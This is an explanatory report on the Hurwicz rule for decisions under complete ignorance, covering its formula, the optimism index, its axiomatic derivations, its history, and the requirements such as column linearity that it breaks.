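# The Hurwicz optimism-pessimism rule and the choice of its index in catastrophic decisions

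## What is the Hurwicz rule?

The Hurwicz rule is a method for choosing between options when the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has no information about their probabilities. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes and recommends the option with the highest score. The weight on the best outcome is the optimism index, written α, which runs from 0 (only the worst outcome counts) to 1 (only the best outcome counts). The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the rule in 1951. It is also called the Hurwicz criterion, the criterion of realism or the optimism-pessimism index.

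### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option open to the chooser, a state is a way the world might be that the chooser does not control, and an outcome is what an act yields in a state. In *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) gives the example of someone who wins a week's holiday in a secret place in a television contest and must decide whether to pack an umbrella. The numbers in brackets are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the winner.

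| Act | It rains | It does not rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | Dry clothes, heavy suitcase (15) | Dry clothes, heavy suitcase (15) |
| No umbrella | Soaked clothes, light suitcase (0) | Dry clothes, light suitcase (18) |

If the winner knew the destination and could look up its rainfall, they could estimate the probability of rain. The usual advice would then be to multiply each utility by the probability of its state, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the larger total. On Hansson's numbers, the umbrella is worth packing if the chance of rain exceeds one in six. This approach is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

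But the destination is secret, so for all the winner knows, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. This is a case of complete ignorance, in which the chooser can list the possible states but knows nothing about how likely each one is.

People may never be completely ignorant in this sense. In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa conceded that the phrase "complete ignorance" is vague. They gave the example of two cooks deciding whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl that already holds five good ones. A farmer with the right statistics knows that eight in a thousand such eggs are rotten, while a city boy looking at an unusually large, speckled brown egg has no basis for estimating the chance.

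The statistician Leonard Savage held that the city boy should form subjective probabilities anyway and use them to maximise expected utility. Sinn (1980) called this the most frequently accepted approach, but complained that it does not tell the chooser which probabilities to form. The Hurwicz rule is for a chooser who finds that complaint persuasive and prefers to decide without probabilities.

### The rival rules

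Some choices are easy even under complete ignorance. If one act does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, the chooser should prefer it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) locates the hard part of the subject in the choices that remain after such comparisons. Here is a small one, in utilities:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
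| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 |

There are several alternatives to Hurwicz's rule for cases like this. Under maximin, the chooser takes the act with the best worst outcome, which is B (5 against 2). Under maximax, the chooser takes the act with the best possible outcome, which is A (10 against 6). Under the Laplace rule, the chooser treats all states as equally probable and takes the act with the highest average utility, which is also A (6 against 5.5).

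Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its utility and the highest utility that any act offers in that state. A's largest regret is 3, in State 2, and B's is 4, in State 1, so minimax regret also selects A.

*Coping with Inductive Risk* lists expected welfare under a subjective probability distribution, maximin, and minimax regret as particularly prominent criteria, but does not list the Hurwicz rule.

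### The formula

For any act a, let M be its highest utility across the states and m its lowest. The Hurwicz score is

H(a) = αM + (1 − α)m

and the chooser takes the act with the highest score. With α = 0 the rule is maximin, and with α = 1 it is maximax. With α = ½, act A scores 6 and act B scores 5.5. These happen to be the Laplace averages too, because when there are only two states the average of an act's utilities just is the average of its best and worst. Once there are three states or more the two rules can part ways, since the Laplace rule counts the outcomes in the middle and the Hurwicz rule ignores them.

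The index α describes the chooser's attitude, not the probability that things turn out well or any other fact about the world. Although the formula looks like an expected utility, α is the weight on each act's best outcome, and different acts can have their best outcomes in different states. Suppose act B yielded 5 in State 1 and 6 in State 2, the reverse of the table. Its Hurwicz score would not change, but α would now be the weight on State 1 for A and on State 2 for B. If these weights were probabilities, State 1 would need a probability of α for A and 1 − α for B, which is consistent only if α is ½.

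The rule also requires more information about value than some of its rivals. Maximin and maximax need only a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, as Hansson points out. The Hurwicz rule weighs a gain in the best outcome against a loss in the worst. Act A's best outcome is 4 better than B's, and its worst outcome is 3 worse. Comparing these differences is meaningful only if a difference of 4 at one end of the scale is larger than a difference of 3 at the other. A scale that allows these comparisons, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale.

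The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, and they don't affect the rule's ranking. If we multiply every utility by a positive number c and add a constant d, an act's score becomes α(cM + d) + (1 − α)(cm + d) = cH(a) + d. Every act's score changes in the same way, so the order of the acts stays the same.

Other ways of stretching the scale can reverse the ranking of the acts, even when they keep all the outcomes in order. If the utilities in the example (10, 6, 5 and 2) are replaced by their square roots, then at α = ½ act A scores about 2.29 and act B about 2.34, so the rule now favors B instead of A.

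The chooser therefore needs a source of interval-scale utilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) that Hurwicz appealed to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose method infers utilities from a person's preferences between lotteries. This is slightly awkward, because a chooser with no probabilities for the decision at hand must still have settled views about lotteries with known odds.

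### The switching value

The act the rule favours can depend on α. In the example, A scores 10α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 8α, and B scores 6α + 5(1 − α), or 5 + α. The scores are equal when 7α = 3, so the switching value, written α*, is 3/7, or about 0.43. The rule chooses A when α is above α* and B when it is below.

The general formula comes from the same steps. Suppose one act has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome. Moving from the second act to the first gains α times the difference in best outcomes and loses (1 − α) times the difference in worst outcomes. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

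α* = (difference in worst outcomes) / (difference in worst outcomes + difference in best outcomes)

which in the example is 3/(3 + 4). Only the ratio of the two differences matters: doubling both of them leaves α* where it was. If one act is ahead at both ends there is no switching value, and every α strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same answer.

This makes the rule easier to use. Few people could say whether their optimism index is 0.55 or 0.6, but to choose between two acts they need only know whether it is above or below α*. In the umbrella example, packing is 15 better on worst outcomes and 3 worse on best outcomes, so α* is 15/(15 + 3), or 5/6. The rule therefore favours leaving the umbrella at home only if the traveller is very optimistic, with an index above 5/6.

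The switching value is also a quick test of how much a published recommendation depends on the chosen α. *Closeness and Decision Making* (2026) applies several decision rules to the question of which link to add to a ring-shaped network of six nodes. The payoff is closeness, a measure of how near the nodes are to one another. A link between opposite nodes gives a highest closeness of 9.75 and a lowest of 9.375, while a link between nodes two steps apart gives 10 and 9. The paper reports that the Hurwicz rule at α = 0.5 favours the link between opposite nodes, as do maximin, the Laplace rule and minimax regret. The two links differ by 0.375 in their lowest values and 0.25 in their highest, so α* is 0.6, and a more optimistic index than that would have reversed the Hurwicz result.

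With more than two acts, some of them may never win at any α. Hansson gives an invented choice between three ways of storing nuclear waste. The rock may stay stable, a geological catastrophe may strike, or people may break into the store. His utilities for the three methods come to this:

| Act | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | 50 |
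| Method 2 | 0 | −900 | 800 |
| Method 3 | −20 | −110 | 20 |

Maximin selects Method 1, maximax selects Method 2, and both minimax regret and the Laplace rule select Method 3, which has an average of −60 against −67 for Method 1 and about −533 for Method 2. The Hurwicz rule cannot recommend Method 3 at any α, because Method 1 has both a better best outcome (−1 against −20) and a better worst outcome (−100 against −110). It recommends Method 1 over Method 2 for any α below 800/801, so only an almost pure maximaxer would choose Method 2.

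### Which outcome gets α

In this report, α is the weight on the best outcome, so a higher α means more optimism. Many sources put α on the worst outcome instead, including Luce and Raiffa, Hansson, and most papers on α-maxmin, a later extension of the rule to ranges of probabilities. Hansson therefore writes that anyone with an index above 1/6 will take the umbrella, which corresponds to an index below 5/6 here. An index from one of these sources can be converted by subtracting it from 1.

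*Closeness and Decision Making* puts α on the best outcome, so its figures need no conversion. Some sources are inconsistent. In *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), another post by Pettigrew, the sentence that introduces the rule puts α on the worst case, but the formula right after it puts α on the best. The safest check is to set α = 1 in the formula and see whether it reduces to maximin or maximax.

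### Where the rule came from

The starting point was maximin. According to Hansson, von Neumann first proposed it as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it in 1950 to "games against nature", where the unknown state of the world takes the opponent's place. An obvious objection to the extension is that choosers have reason to expect the worst from an opponent who wants them to lose, but nature is not such an opponent.

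Luce and Raiffa illustrated the complaint with an act that yields 0 or 100 and another that yields 1 for certain. Maximin chooses the certain 1, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. The Hurwicz rule chooses the gamble if the weight on the best outcome exceeds just 0.01 in the first case and one in a hundred billion in the second.

Two replacements for maximin appeared in 1951. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Savage's review of Wald's book criticised it for considering only the worst states and proposed minimax regret. Sinn also credits Niehans, who had the idea in 1948. Hurwicz kept the utilities unchanged and considered the best outcome as well as the worst.

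Hurwicz set out the rule in discussion papers of the Cowles Commission, an American research body in mathematical economics. Number 356 in its statistics series, a three-page note dated February 1951 and titled "A Class of Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance", contains the rule in its usual form. Boot (1965), in *Decision criteria*, lists it as mimeographed, meaning that it circulated as a duplicated typescript. Number 370, "Optimality Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance", followed at the end of the year and derived a wider family of rules from a set of axioms. Hurwicz later reworked that result with the economist Kenneth Arrow in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online edition 2011). The basic idea may be slightly older. Hansson, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, notes that the economist G. L. S. Shackle had brought it up in 1949.

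It is less clear how attached Hurwicz was to the index. Luce and Raiffa have him say that he first favored maximin and invented the index only as a concession to people who found maximin too gloomy. They put this in the conditional, as something he would argue "facetiously perhaps", so it is weak evidence of what he thought.

Pettigrew, who read the surrounding Cowles notes, instead thinks Hurwicz cared chiefly about the whole class of rules that depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes. A fixed α gives one such rule, but the weights could also vary with the size of the two outcomes or the gap between them. The title of the February note fits that reading. Hurwicz does not argue for a particular value of α in either account.

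## Which assumptions lead to the rule, and do they fix the index?

Hurwicz's second paper of 1951, and the version he published with Arrow in 1972, start from four axioms, which are requirements that any sensible way of choosing under complete ignorance should meet. The axioms look weak, but anyone who accepts them must judge an act only by its best and worst outcomes. They do not require a weighted average of the two, and they do not fix the weight on the best outcome.

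### The four axioms

For Arrow and Hurwicz, a decision problem P is a collection of acts that share a list of states. A criterion f selects from P a choice set f(P) of best acts, which has more than one member when acts tie. The middle column of the table follows Maskin's (1979) compact restatement of their axioms in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*.

The right-hand column gives the simpler form from Pettigrew's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, which compares acts in pairs. There, a ≽ b means act a is at least as good as act b, a ≻ b means a is better, and a ~ b means they are equally good. In both columns, a(w) or d(w) is what the act yields in state w.

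| Axiom | Choice-set form | Preference form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | If P₁ ⊆ P₂ and P₁ contains some member of f(P₂), then f(P₁) = P₁ ∩ f(P₂) | a ≽ a; and if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c |
| Relabelling | If P′ is P with its states renamed one for one, then d ∈ f(P) exactly when its renamed version is in f(P′) | If b is a with its outcomes reshuffled among the states, then a ~ b |
| Column duplication | If P′ is P with duplicate states deleted, then d ∈ f(P) exactly when its shortened version is in f(P′) | If neither a nor b distinguishes states v and w, then merging v and w does not change whether a ≽ b |
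| Dominance | If d ∈ f(P), and d′ in P has d′(w) ≥ d(w) in every state w, then d′ ∈ f(P) | If a(w) ≥ b(w) in every state w, then a ≽ b; if a(w) > b(w) in every state w, then a ≻ b |

Consistency means that the ranking of two acts does not depend on which other acts are available. Luce and Raiffa (1957) illustrate a violation with a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis when he thinks he must answer yes or no. A nurse reminds him that he may also answer "undecided", and he switches to "not tubercular".

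They also describe a violation that seems reasonable. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak, then learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. He detests both but switches to steak, because in his experience only good restaurants serve them. The longer menu has given him evidence about the state of the world. It is therefore reasonable to require consistency only when the list of options provides no such evidence.

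Relabelling is the axiom that represents ignorance about which state will occur. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather has no reason to care whether the good outcome falls in the state called "rain" or the one called "no rain", but a traveller who thinks rain is likely does, and should reject the axiom.

Column duplication takes the idea of ignorance further. Luce and Raiffa compare these two problems:

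| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

| Act | State 1 | States 2 to 4 merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 |

The Laplace rule ranks B above A in the first problem (3.75 against 3) and A above B in the second (4 against 2.5). A defender of column duplication replies that only the description has changed. Counting the merged state as three times as likely as State 1 requires some knowledge about likelihoods, which a completely ignorant chooser lacks. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, reports that Ken Binmore, who wrote the textbook *Rational Decisions*, counts column duplication among the indispensable axioms. For Arrow and Hurwicz, the most important difference between their approach and subjective probability is that theirs does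 not presuppose a fixed list of states.

The two columns of the first table differ in strength. In the choice-set form, a chooser who finds every act equally good, so that f(P) is always P, satisfies all four axioms. Pettigrew's dominance axiom rules this out because its second half requires strict dominance. But choice-set consistency implies a complete ranking of the acts, as Maskin notes, while the preference form allows some pairs of acts to be unranked.

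### Why the middle outcomes drop out

The theorem concerns the pair (M, m), an act's best and worst utilities. In Maskin's statement, a criterion satisfies the four choice-set axioms if and only if it ranks these pairs and selects the acts whose pairs rank highest. The ranking must place one pair at least as high as another whenever its M and m are both at least as large.

The proof is short in the preference form. Take an act with three states that yields m, x and M, where x lies between the other two, and write it as (m, x, M). Begin with only two states. The acts (m, M) and (M, m) differ only in which state has the good outcome, so by relabelling

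(m, M) ~ (M, m)

Now split the first state into two copies. Neither act distinguishes the copies, so by column duplication the verdict carries over:

(m, m, M) ~ (M, M, m)

Reshuffling the outcomes of the right-hand act gives, by relabelling again,

(M, M, m) ~ (m, M, M)

and by transitivity the two steps combine into

(m, m, M) ~ (m, M, M)

So an act is exactly as good when its middle outcome equals the worst as when it equals the best. Any other middle outcome x lies between these extremes, and dominance squeezes it:

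(m, M, M) ≽ (m, x, M) ≽ (m, m, M)

The acts at the two ends are equally good, so the act between them is as good as either. If the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 10, then (0, 9, 10) and (0, 1, 10) are equally good. Pettigrew sketches only the three-state case, but the same steps work with more states if we split the first state into as many copies as the problem needs.

The remaining step is to compare acts with different extremes. Suppose a has worst outcome m and best outcome M, and both are better than the corresponding outcomes m′ and M′ of b. By the result so far, a is as good as (m, m, M), and b is as good as (m′, m′, M′). The first of these is better in every state, so a ≻ b by strict dominance. For example, (2, 2, 10) must rank above (9, 9, 1) because its worst and best outcomes are each 1 unit better, even though it is 7 units worse in two of the three states.

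Pettigrew finds it remarkable that such plausible axioms restrict the chooser so severely, and he treats the theorem partly as a reason to be wary of the axioms. The indifference between (m, m, M) and (m, M, M) conflicts with admissibility, and Gustafsson uses that conflict to prove an impossibility theorem. A reader who finds it obvious that middle outcomes should sometimes matter can instead conclude that one of the axioms is false.

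### Giving up an axiom

Each of the four axioms is necessary for the result, because for each one there is a rule that violates it, satisfies the other three, and depends on outcomes between the best and the worst.

The Laplace rule violates column duplication, as the example above showed. Expected utility with fixed probabilities violates relabelling. With two states, relabelling requires probabilities of ½ and ½. If the second state is then split in two, relabelling requires ⅓ for each of the three states, but a fixed distribution still assigns ½ to the first.

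Luce and Raiffa consider a compromise in which the chooser deletes duplicate states and then applies the Laplace rule. This gives up consistency. Suppose act A yields (10, 0, 0) and act B yields (0, 9, 9). The second and third states are duplicates, so they merge, and A wins with an average of 5 against 4.5. Now add a useless act C that yields (0, 0, 1). The second and third states now differ, so they no longer merge, and B wins with an average of 6 against about 3.3 for A.

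The fourth option gives up dominance. Gustafsson discusses a variant of the Laplace rule that treats an act's distinct possible outcomes, instead of the states, as equally probable. The act (0, 0, 10) has two distinct outcomes, which average 5. The act (0, 1, 10) is better in the second state and equal in the others, but its three distinct outcomes average about 3.7, so this variant ranks it lower.

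A less drastic change is to drop only the requirement that indifference be transitive. The proof combined two indifferences, one between (m, m, M) and (M, M, m) and the other between (M, M, m) and (m, M, M). A chooser might accept both and still prefer (m, M, M) to (m, m, M), because (m, M, M) is better in the middle state and no worse elsewhere. In the same way, people are often indifferent between neighbouring shades of paint in a row but not between the first and the last.

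In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, Jaffray and Cohen (1980) required choices to remain the same under various changes to the states. They found that any criterion meeting this requirement must involve intransitive indifference and is incompatible with personal probabilities for events. To a first approximation, these criteria depend only on an act's best and worst outcomes, but particular events also have second-order effects. The axioms of Arrow and Hurwicz exclude such effects.

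This result helps explain why the rule ignores the middle outcomes. Transitive indifference reduces their influence to exactly zero. But even without it, the best and worst outcomes keep most of their influence, so a critic who thinks the middle outcomes should count heavily has to reject more than transitive indifference.

### A class of rules

The four axioms together do not imply the Hurwicz formula. They imply that an act is preferred when both its best and its worst outcomes are better than the other act's, but they do not determine how to rank two acts when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome. The optimism index matters only in that second case.

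One rule in the class is maximin with ties broken by the best outcome. The chooser looks first at the worst outcomes, and looks at the best outcomes only if the worst are equal. Consider three acts:

| Act | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Z | 1 | 2 |

This tie-breaking rule ranks Z above X, and X above Y. No Hurwicz index reproduces the rule. With α = 0, X and Z tie. With any α above 0, Y beats X if Y's best outcome is large enough, whereas the tie-breaking rule ranks Y below X no matter how large that outcome is.

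Another member gives the best outcome less weight as the gap between best and worst widens. For instance, a chooser could score each act by m + ln(1 + M − m), where ln is the natural logarithm. This score rises when either the best or the worst outcome improves, so it satisfies all four axioms. Each further unit of gap adds less to the score than the one before, whereas under the Hurwicz rule every unit adds α.

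The same looseness appears in a theorem that does not use states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, consider a chooser who knows only the set of possible consequences of each act and cannot list the states that would produce them. They keep the consistency axiom and replace the other three with one. Under the new axiom, if every consequence of one act is at least as good as every consequence of another, adding the same extra consequence to both must not make the first act worse than the second.

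This is enough to show that intermediate consequences don't affect a set's ranking. Every consequence in {M} is at least as good as every consequence in {x, M}, so after adding m to both, {m, M} is at least as good as {m, x, M}. Likewise, every consequence in {m, x} is at least as good as every consequence in {m}, so after adding M to both, {m, x, M} is at least as good as {m, M}. The two sets are therefore equally good.

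Ben Larbi and colleagues stress that their theorem yields a family of criteria, including maximin, maximax, maximin with ties broken by the best outcome, and the Hurwicz rule. Their setting builds in something like column duplication, since a set of consequences contains no information about how many states lead to each one. The theorem therefore extends the Arrow-Hurwicz result to choosers with less information, and gives little independent support to someone who doubts column duplication.

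### What makes the weight constant

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), a RAND research memorandum, compares the main decision rules by the axioms they satisfy, as does the version John Milnor published three years later. The axioms that single out the Hurwicz rule are a complete ranking of acts, independence from added acts, relabelling, column duplication, strict dominance, continuity and linearity. All except continuity and linearity are close to the axioms already introduced.

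Continuity means that if a is at least as good as b in every problem in a sequence, and the utilities in that sequence approach those of a final problem, then b is not better than a in the final problem. Linearity means that the ranking stays the same when we multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each.

These two axioms eliminate the two rival rules above. Maximin with ties broken by the best outcome fails continuity, as a pair of acts from Luce and Raiffa shows. One act yields (0, 4) and the other (1/n, 3). However large n is, the second act wins because its worst outcome is better. In the limit the second act yields (0, 3), so the worst outcomes tie and the first act wins on its best outcome.

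The logarithmic rule fails linearity because multiplying every utility by ten can reverse its ranking of two acts. An act that yields 0 or 2 scores ln 3, or about 1.10, and so ranks above a certain 1, which scores 1. When every utility is ten times larger, the act yields 0 or 20 and scores only about 3.04, so it ranks below the certain 10, which scores 10.

With both axioms in hand, the formula follows in a few lines. Maskin sets out the argument, following Milnor. Since only the extremes matter, compare an act that yields 0 at worst and 1 at best with an act that yields a certain amount c:

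1. By strict dominance, the uncertain act is better than any certain amount below 0 and worse than any certain amount above 1.
2. Somewhere between 0 and 1, then, the preference switches. Let α be the point where it does. By continuity, the uncertain act and a certain α are equally good.
3. By linearity, multiply both acts by M − m and add m. An act with worst outcome m and best outcome M is then as good as a certain m + α(M − m), which equals αM + (1 − α)m.

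The last expression is the Hurwicz score. Each act is worth the same as receiving its score for certain, and by strict dominance a higher certain amount is better, so the chooser ranks acts by their scores. For example, if the uncertain act with outcomes 0 and 1 is worth a certain 0.3, an act with outcomes 2 and 12 is worth a certain 5.

Maskin also considered dropping the continuity assumption. The criterion then still has an index α and chooses only acts that the Hurwicz rule with that index would allow, but it may reject some of them. For example, maximin with ties broken by the best outcome chooses only from the acts that plain maximin allows. Continuity therefore matters only for ties. The weight stays the same from one decision to the next because of linearity.

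### One judgement in place of continuity

Luce and Raiffa derive the same formula in a way that shows the chooser's own contribution more clearly. They combine the axioms for extremes with an axiom that the choice must not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. They then ask the chooser for one judgement, comparing an uncertain act with possible outcomes 0 and 1 to an act that yields x for certain. Suppose the chooser can name a threshold such that the uncertain act is among the best when x is at or below it, and the certain act is among the best when x is at or above it. The chooser must then follow the Hurwicz rule with α equal to that threshold.

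If the threshold is 3/8, for example, the weight on the best outcome is 3/8 in every other decision too. Luce and Raiffa describe the general method as committing to some axioms, deciding a few simple cases by judgement, and using the axioms to extend those judgements to the hard cases.

They consider scale invariance one of the axioms so innocuous that anyone who seriously disputes them has misunderstood the problem. The axiom is hard to reject as a claim about units of measurement.

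But linearity in Maskin's formulation is also a more substantial requirement. If two different decisions are measured on a single scale and one has, say, a thousand times the stakes of the other, the chooser must solve both in the same way. A rule whose only inputs are utility numbers cannot treat larger stakes differently from the same stakes in smaller units, because the numbers are identical. Someone who wants to be more cautious when more is at stake must therefore add another input, such as a named outcome that serves as a fixed reference point. This position is coherent, and the argument from units does not refute it.

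The formula also requires an interval scale. Maskin found it odd to take that scale from preferences between lotteries, so he tried working without it. Without the scale, the theorem about extremes still holds, because it uses only the order of the outcomes, but the derivation of α fails.

Maskin instead proves a result about choosers whose decisions depend only on how the outcomes rank. He keeps consistency, relabelling, column duplication, strict dominance and continuity, and adds weak pessimism, which requires the chooser to reject, at least once, an act whose best outcome is better than that of an act they choose. Maximin is the only criterion that meets all these conditions.

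### The price of an interval

A third derivation concerns investments whose gain is known only to lie between a and b. In *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, Urenda and Kreinovich ask what price f(a, b) an investor should be willing to pay for such an investment. They require that the price lie between a and b, that it not fall when either bound rises, and that it be additive, meaning that the price of two investments together equals the sum of their separate prices.

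An interval from a to b is the sum of a certain a and an interval from 0 to b − a. The certain part has a price of exactly a, because its bounds coincide. For the rest, let g(t) be the price of an interval from 0 to t. Additivity gives g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t), and a function with this property that never decreases must have the form g(t) = αt. Since the price of an interval from 0 to t lies between 0 and t, α lies between 0 and 1. The total price is

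f(a, b) = a + α(b − a) = αb + (1 − α)a

The same formula follows without additivity. If the price scales with the unit of money, and adding a fixed amount to both bounds adds the same amount to the price, then the price of the interval from 0 to 1 determines the price of every interval from a to b, because stretching the first interval by a factor of b − a and shifting it by a gives the second. This is Luce and Raiffa's argument with money in place of utility.

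An investor might object to additivity because two investments can be related. If one does well exactly when the other does badly, their combined return varies less than the sum of the two ranges suggests. Urenda and Kreinovich reply by considering every possible relation between the two returns.

Suppose two investments each yield between 0 and 1. The Hurwicz price of the pair ranges from α to 1 + α, depending on how the returns are related. An investor who does not know the relation can apply the rule again to this range, which gives α(1 + α) + (1 − α)α = 2α, the sum of the two investments' separate prices. Urenda and Kreinovich prove that this equality holds in general and present it as a further argument for the rule. It is better evidence that the rule is consistent with itself, because the calculation uses the rule, with the same α, at both stages.

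The interval setting also leaves less to prove, because an investor who knows only two bounds has no middle outcomes to ignore. The derivation therefore supports the weighted average, but the case for ignoring middle outcomes still depends on Arrow and Hurwicz's argument.

### Every index passes

None of these derivations selects a value for α. Every α from 0 to 1 satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for the Hurwicz rule. Renaming, splitting or merging states leaves an act's best and worst outcomes unchanged. Each act's score depends only on its own outcomes, so adding other acts cannot change how two acts compare. If one act is better than another in every state, its best and worst outcomes are both higher, and so is any weighted average of them. Small changes in utilities change the score only slightly. Changing the unit or zero of the utility scale transforms every score in the same way.

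The axioms do exclude values of α below 0 or above 1. With α = 1.2, for example, the worst outcome would have a weight of −0.2. An act yielding 0 or 10 would then score 12, while an act yielding 9 or 11 would score only 11.4, even though both its worst and best outcomes are better. Dominance forbids this ranking and so limits α to values from 0 to 1, but it does not narrow the range further.

Adding convexity to the axioms would fix the index α at 0, which gives maximin, because the rule violates convexity at every higher index. But Milnor's axioms for the rule do not include convexity, and without such an addition α comes from the chooser. In the proof from Milnor's axioms, α is the point where the chooser's preference switches. In Luce and Raiffa's version it is a threshold that the chooser names, and for Urenda and Kreinovich it is the price an investor would pay for a gain somewhere between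 0 and 1. Choosers who set that price at 0.01 and at 0.99 both satisfy the axioms, but they will disagree about almost every act that offers a better best outcome in exchange for a worse worst one.

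## Which reasonable requirements does the rule break?

Every index from 0 to 1 satisfies the axioms behind the Hurwicz rule, but the rule breaks three other requirements that look just as reasonable: column linearity, convexity and admissibility.

The Hurwicz rule does satisfy column duplication, because splitting a state doesn't change any act's best or worst outcome. The Laplace rule fails this requirement.

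### Milnor's comparison

Milnor tested four rules against ten requirements. The table follows the version Luce and Raiffa print, and Maskin's restatement of the theorems matches it for the Laplace, maximin and Hurwicz rules. The Hurwicz column assumes an index above 0, since an index of 0 gives maximin.

| Requirement | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
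| Ordering: the rule ranks all the acts, without cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry: the names of acts and states don't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity: the zero and unit of utility don't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction: adding an act does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
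| Column linearity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Special row adjunction: adding an inferior act does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Minimax regret fails row adjunction because an act's regret depends on which other acts are available. Luce and Raiffa give three acts that yield (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). If only the last two are available, their largest regrets are 6 and 8, so minimax regret selects (0, 10, 4). When the first act is also available, the largest regrets are 9, 10 and 8, so it selects (5, 2, 10).

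Suppes (1955), in *Decision Processes*, a review of the volume containing Milnor's published article, noted that none of the four rules satisfies the whole list of requirements. This doesn't show which rule is best, and the comparison depends heavily on which requirements are used. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) finds convincing arguments for rejecting the Laplace and minimax regret rules, and a strong argument in favour of the Hurwicz rule. But it tests the rules against Arrow and Hurwicz's four axioms, which include neither column linearity nor convexity. Neither list includes admissibility, which only Laplace satisfies among the four rules.

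### Column linearity

Column linearity requires that adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state not change the ranking of the acts. Suppose a chooser with α = 0.25 faces acts A and B, then learns that State 1 adds 10 to the utility of either act.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Hurwicz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| A with the bonus | 14 | 4 | 6.5 |
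| B with the bonus | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The chooser prefers A without the bonus and B with it, although the bonus is the same for both acts. In this example, the ranking reverses at every index below 0.4 or above 0.6. Examples with a third state produce reversals at the indices in between. At α = 0.5, (0, 0, 10) scores 5 and (4, 4, 4) scores 4, but after both acts receive a bonus of 10 in the first state, the first act still scores 5 and the second scores 9.

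The reversals happen because the rule attaches α to outcomes instead of states. A large enough bonus in State 1 makes State 1 the best state for both acts, so its utilities get the weight α. The same bonus in State 2 would give that weight to State 2. The weight each state gets therefore depends on a bonus that the chooser cannot influence.

The statistician Herman Rubin supported the requirement with an argument that Luce and Raiffa report. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which of two problems the chooser faces, and the chooser must pick an act before the coin lands. Heads leads to the original problem, in which A yields (4, 4) and B yields (0, 10). Tails leads to a problem in which both acts yield (10, 0). The choice makes a difference only on heads, so the chooser should pick the act that is best in the original problem.

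Averaged over the coin, A yields (7, 2) and B yields (5, 5), which are half the utilities in the bottom two rows of the table. A Hurwicz chooser with α = 0.25 scores A at 3.25 and B at 5, and so picks B. If the coin then landed heads and the chooser could reconsider, they would switch to A, even though the coin carries no information about the state.

The best reply is that a bonus can change which state is the worse one. Luce and Raiffa give the example of a slightly pessimistic chooser, who acts as if the worse state were somewhat more likely. If one act yields (0, −9) and another yields (−10, 0), State 1 is worse, so the chooser takes the first act. Suppose a fair coin now decides between this problem and one in which both acts yield (1,000, 0). The expected payoffs become (500, −4.5) and (495, 0). State 2 is now worse, so the chooser takes the second act. The Hurwicz rule gives the same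 pair of choices at any index below 9/19, or about 0.47.

Luce and Raiffa answer that this habit of mind would also lead people to choose (100, 0) over (500, −0.01), which seems wrong. This is a good objection to maximin but a weak one to the Hurwicz rule, which selects (100, 0) only if α is below about one in 40,000. They also suspect that people who find the mixed problem hard will accept Rubin's axiom once they see it and use it to decide, but they concede that the axiom's appeal is a matter of taste.

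However, the pessimist's reply needs the strong assumption that evenness across states is valuable in itself. The familiar point that a loss matters less to people who have plenty cannot support the reply, because the bonus is measured in utility, and the utility scale already allows for that.

Maskin introduced a related requirement that adding a state in which all acts yield the same outcome should not change the choice. The Hurwicz rule breaks it. Suppose A and B, without the bonus, both yield −1,000 in an added third state. Their worst outcomes are now equal, so B wins on its best outcome at every index above 0. The unavoidable disaster makes even a very pessimistic chooser act like a maximaxer. If both acts instead yield 1,000 in the third state, their best outcomes are equal and A wins on its worst outcome at every index below 1, so even an optimist acts like a maximiner.

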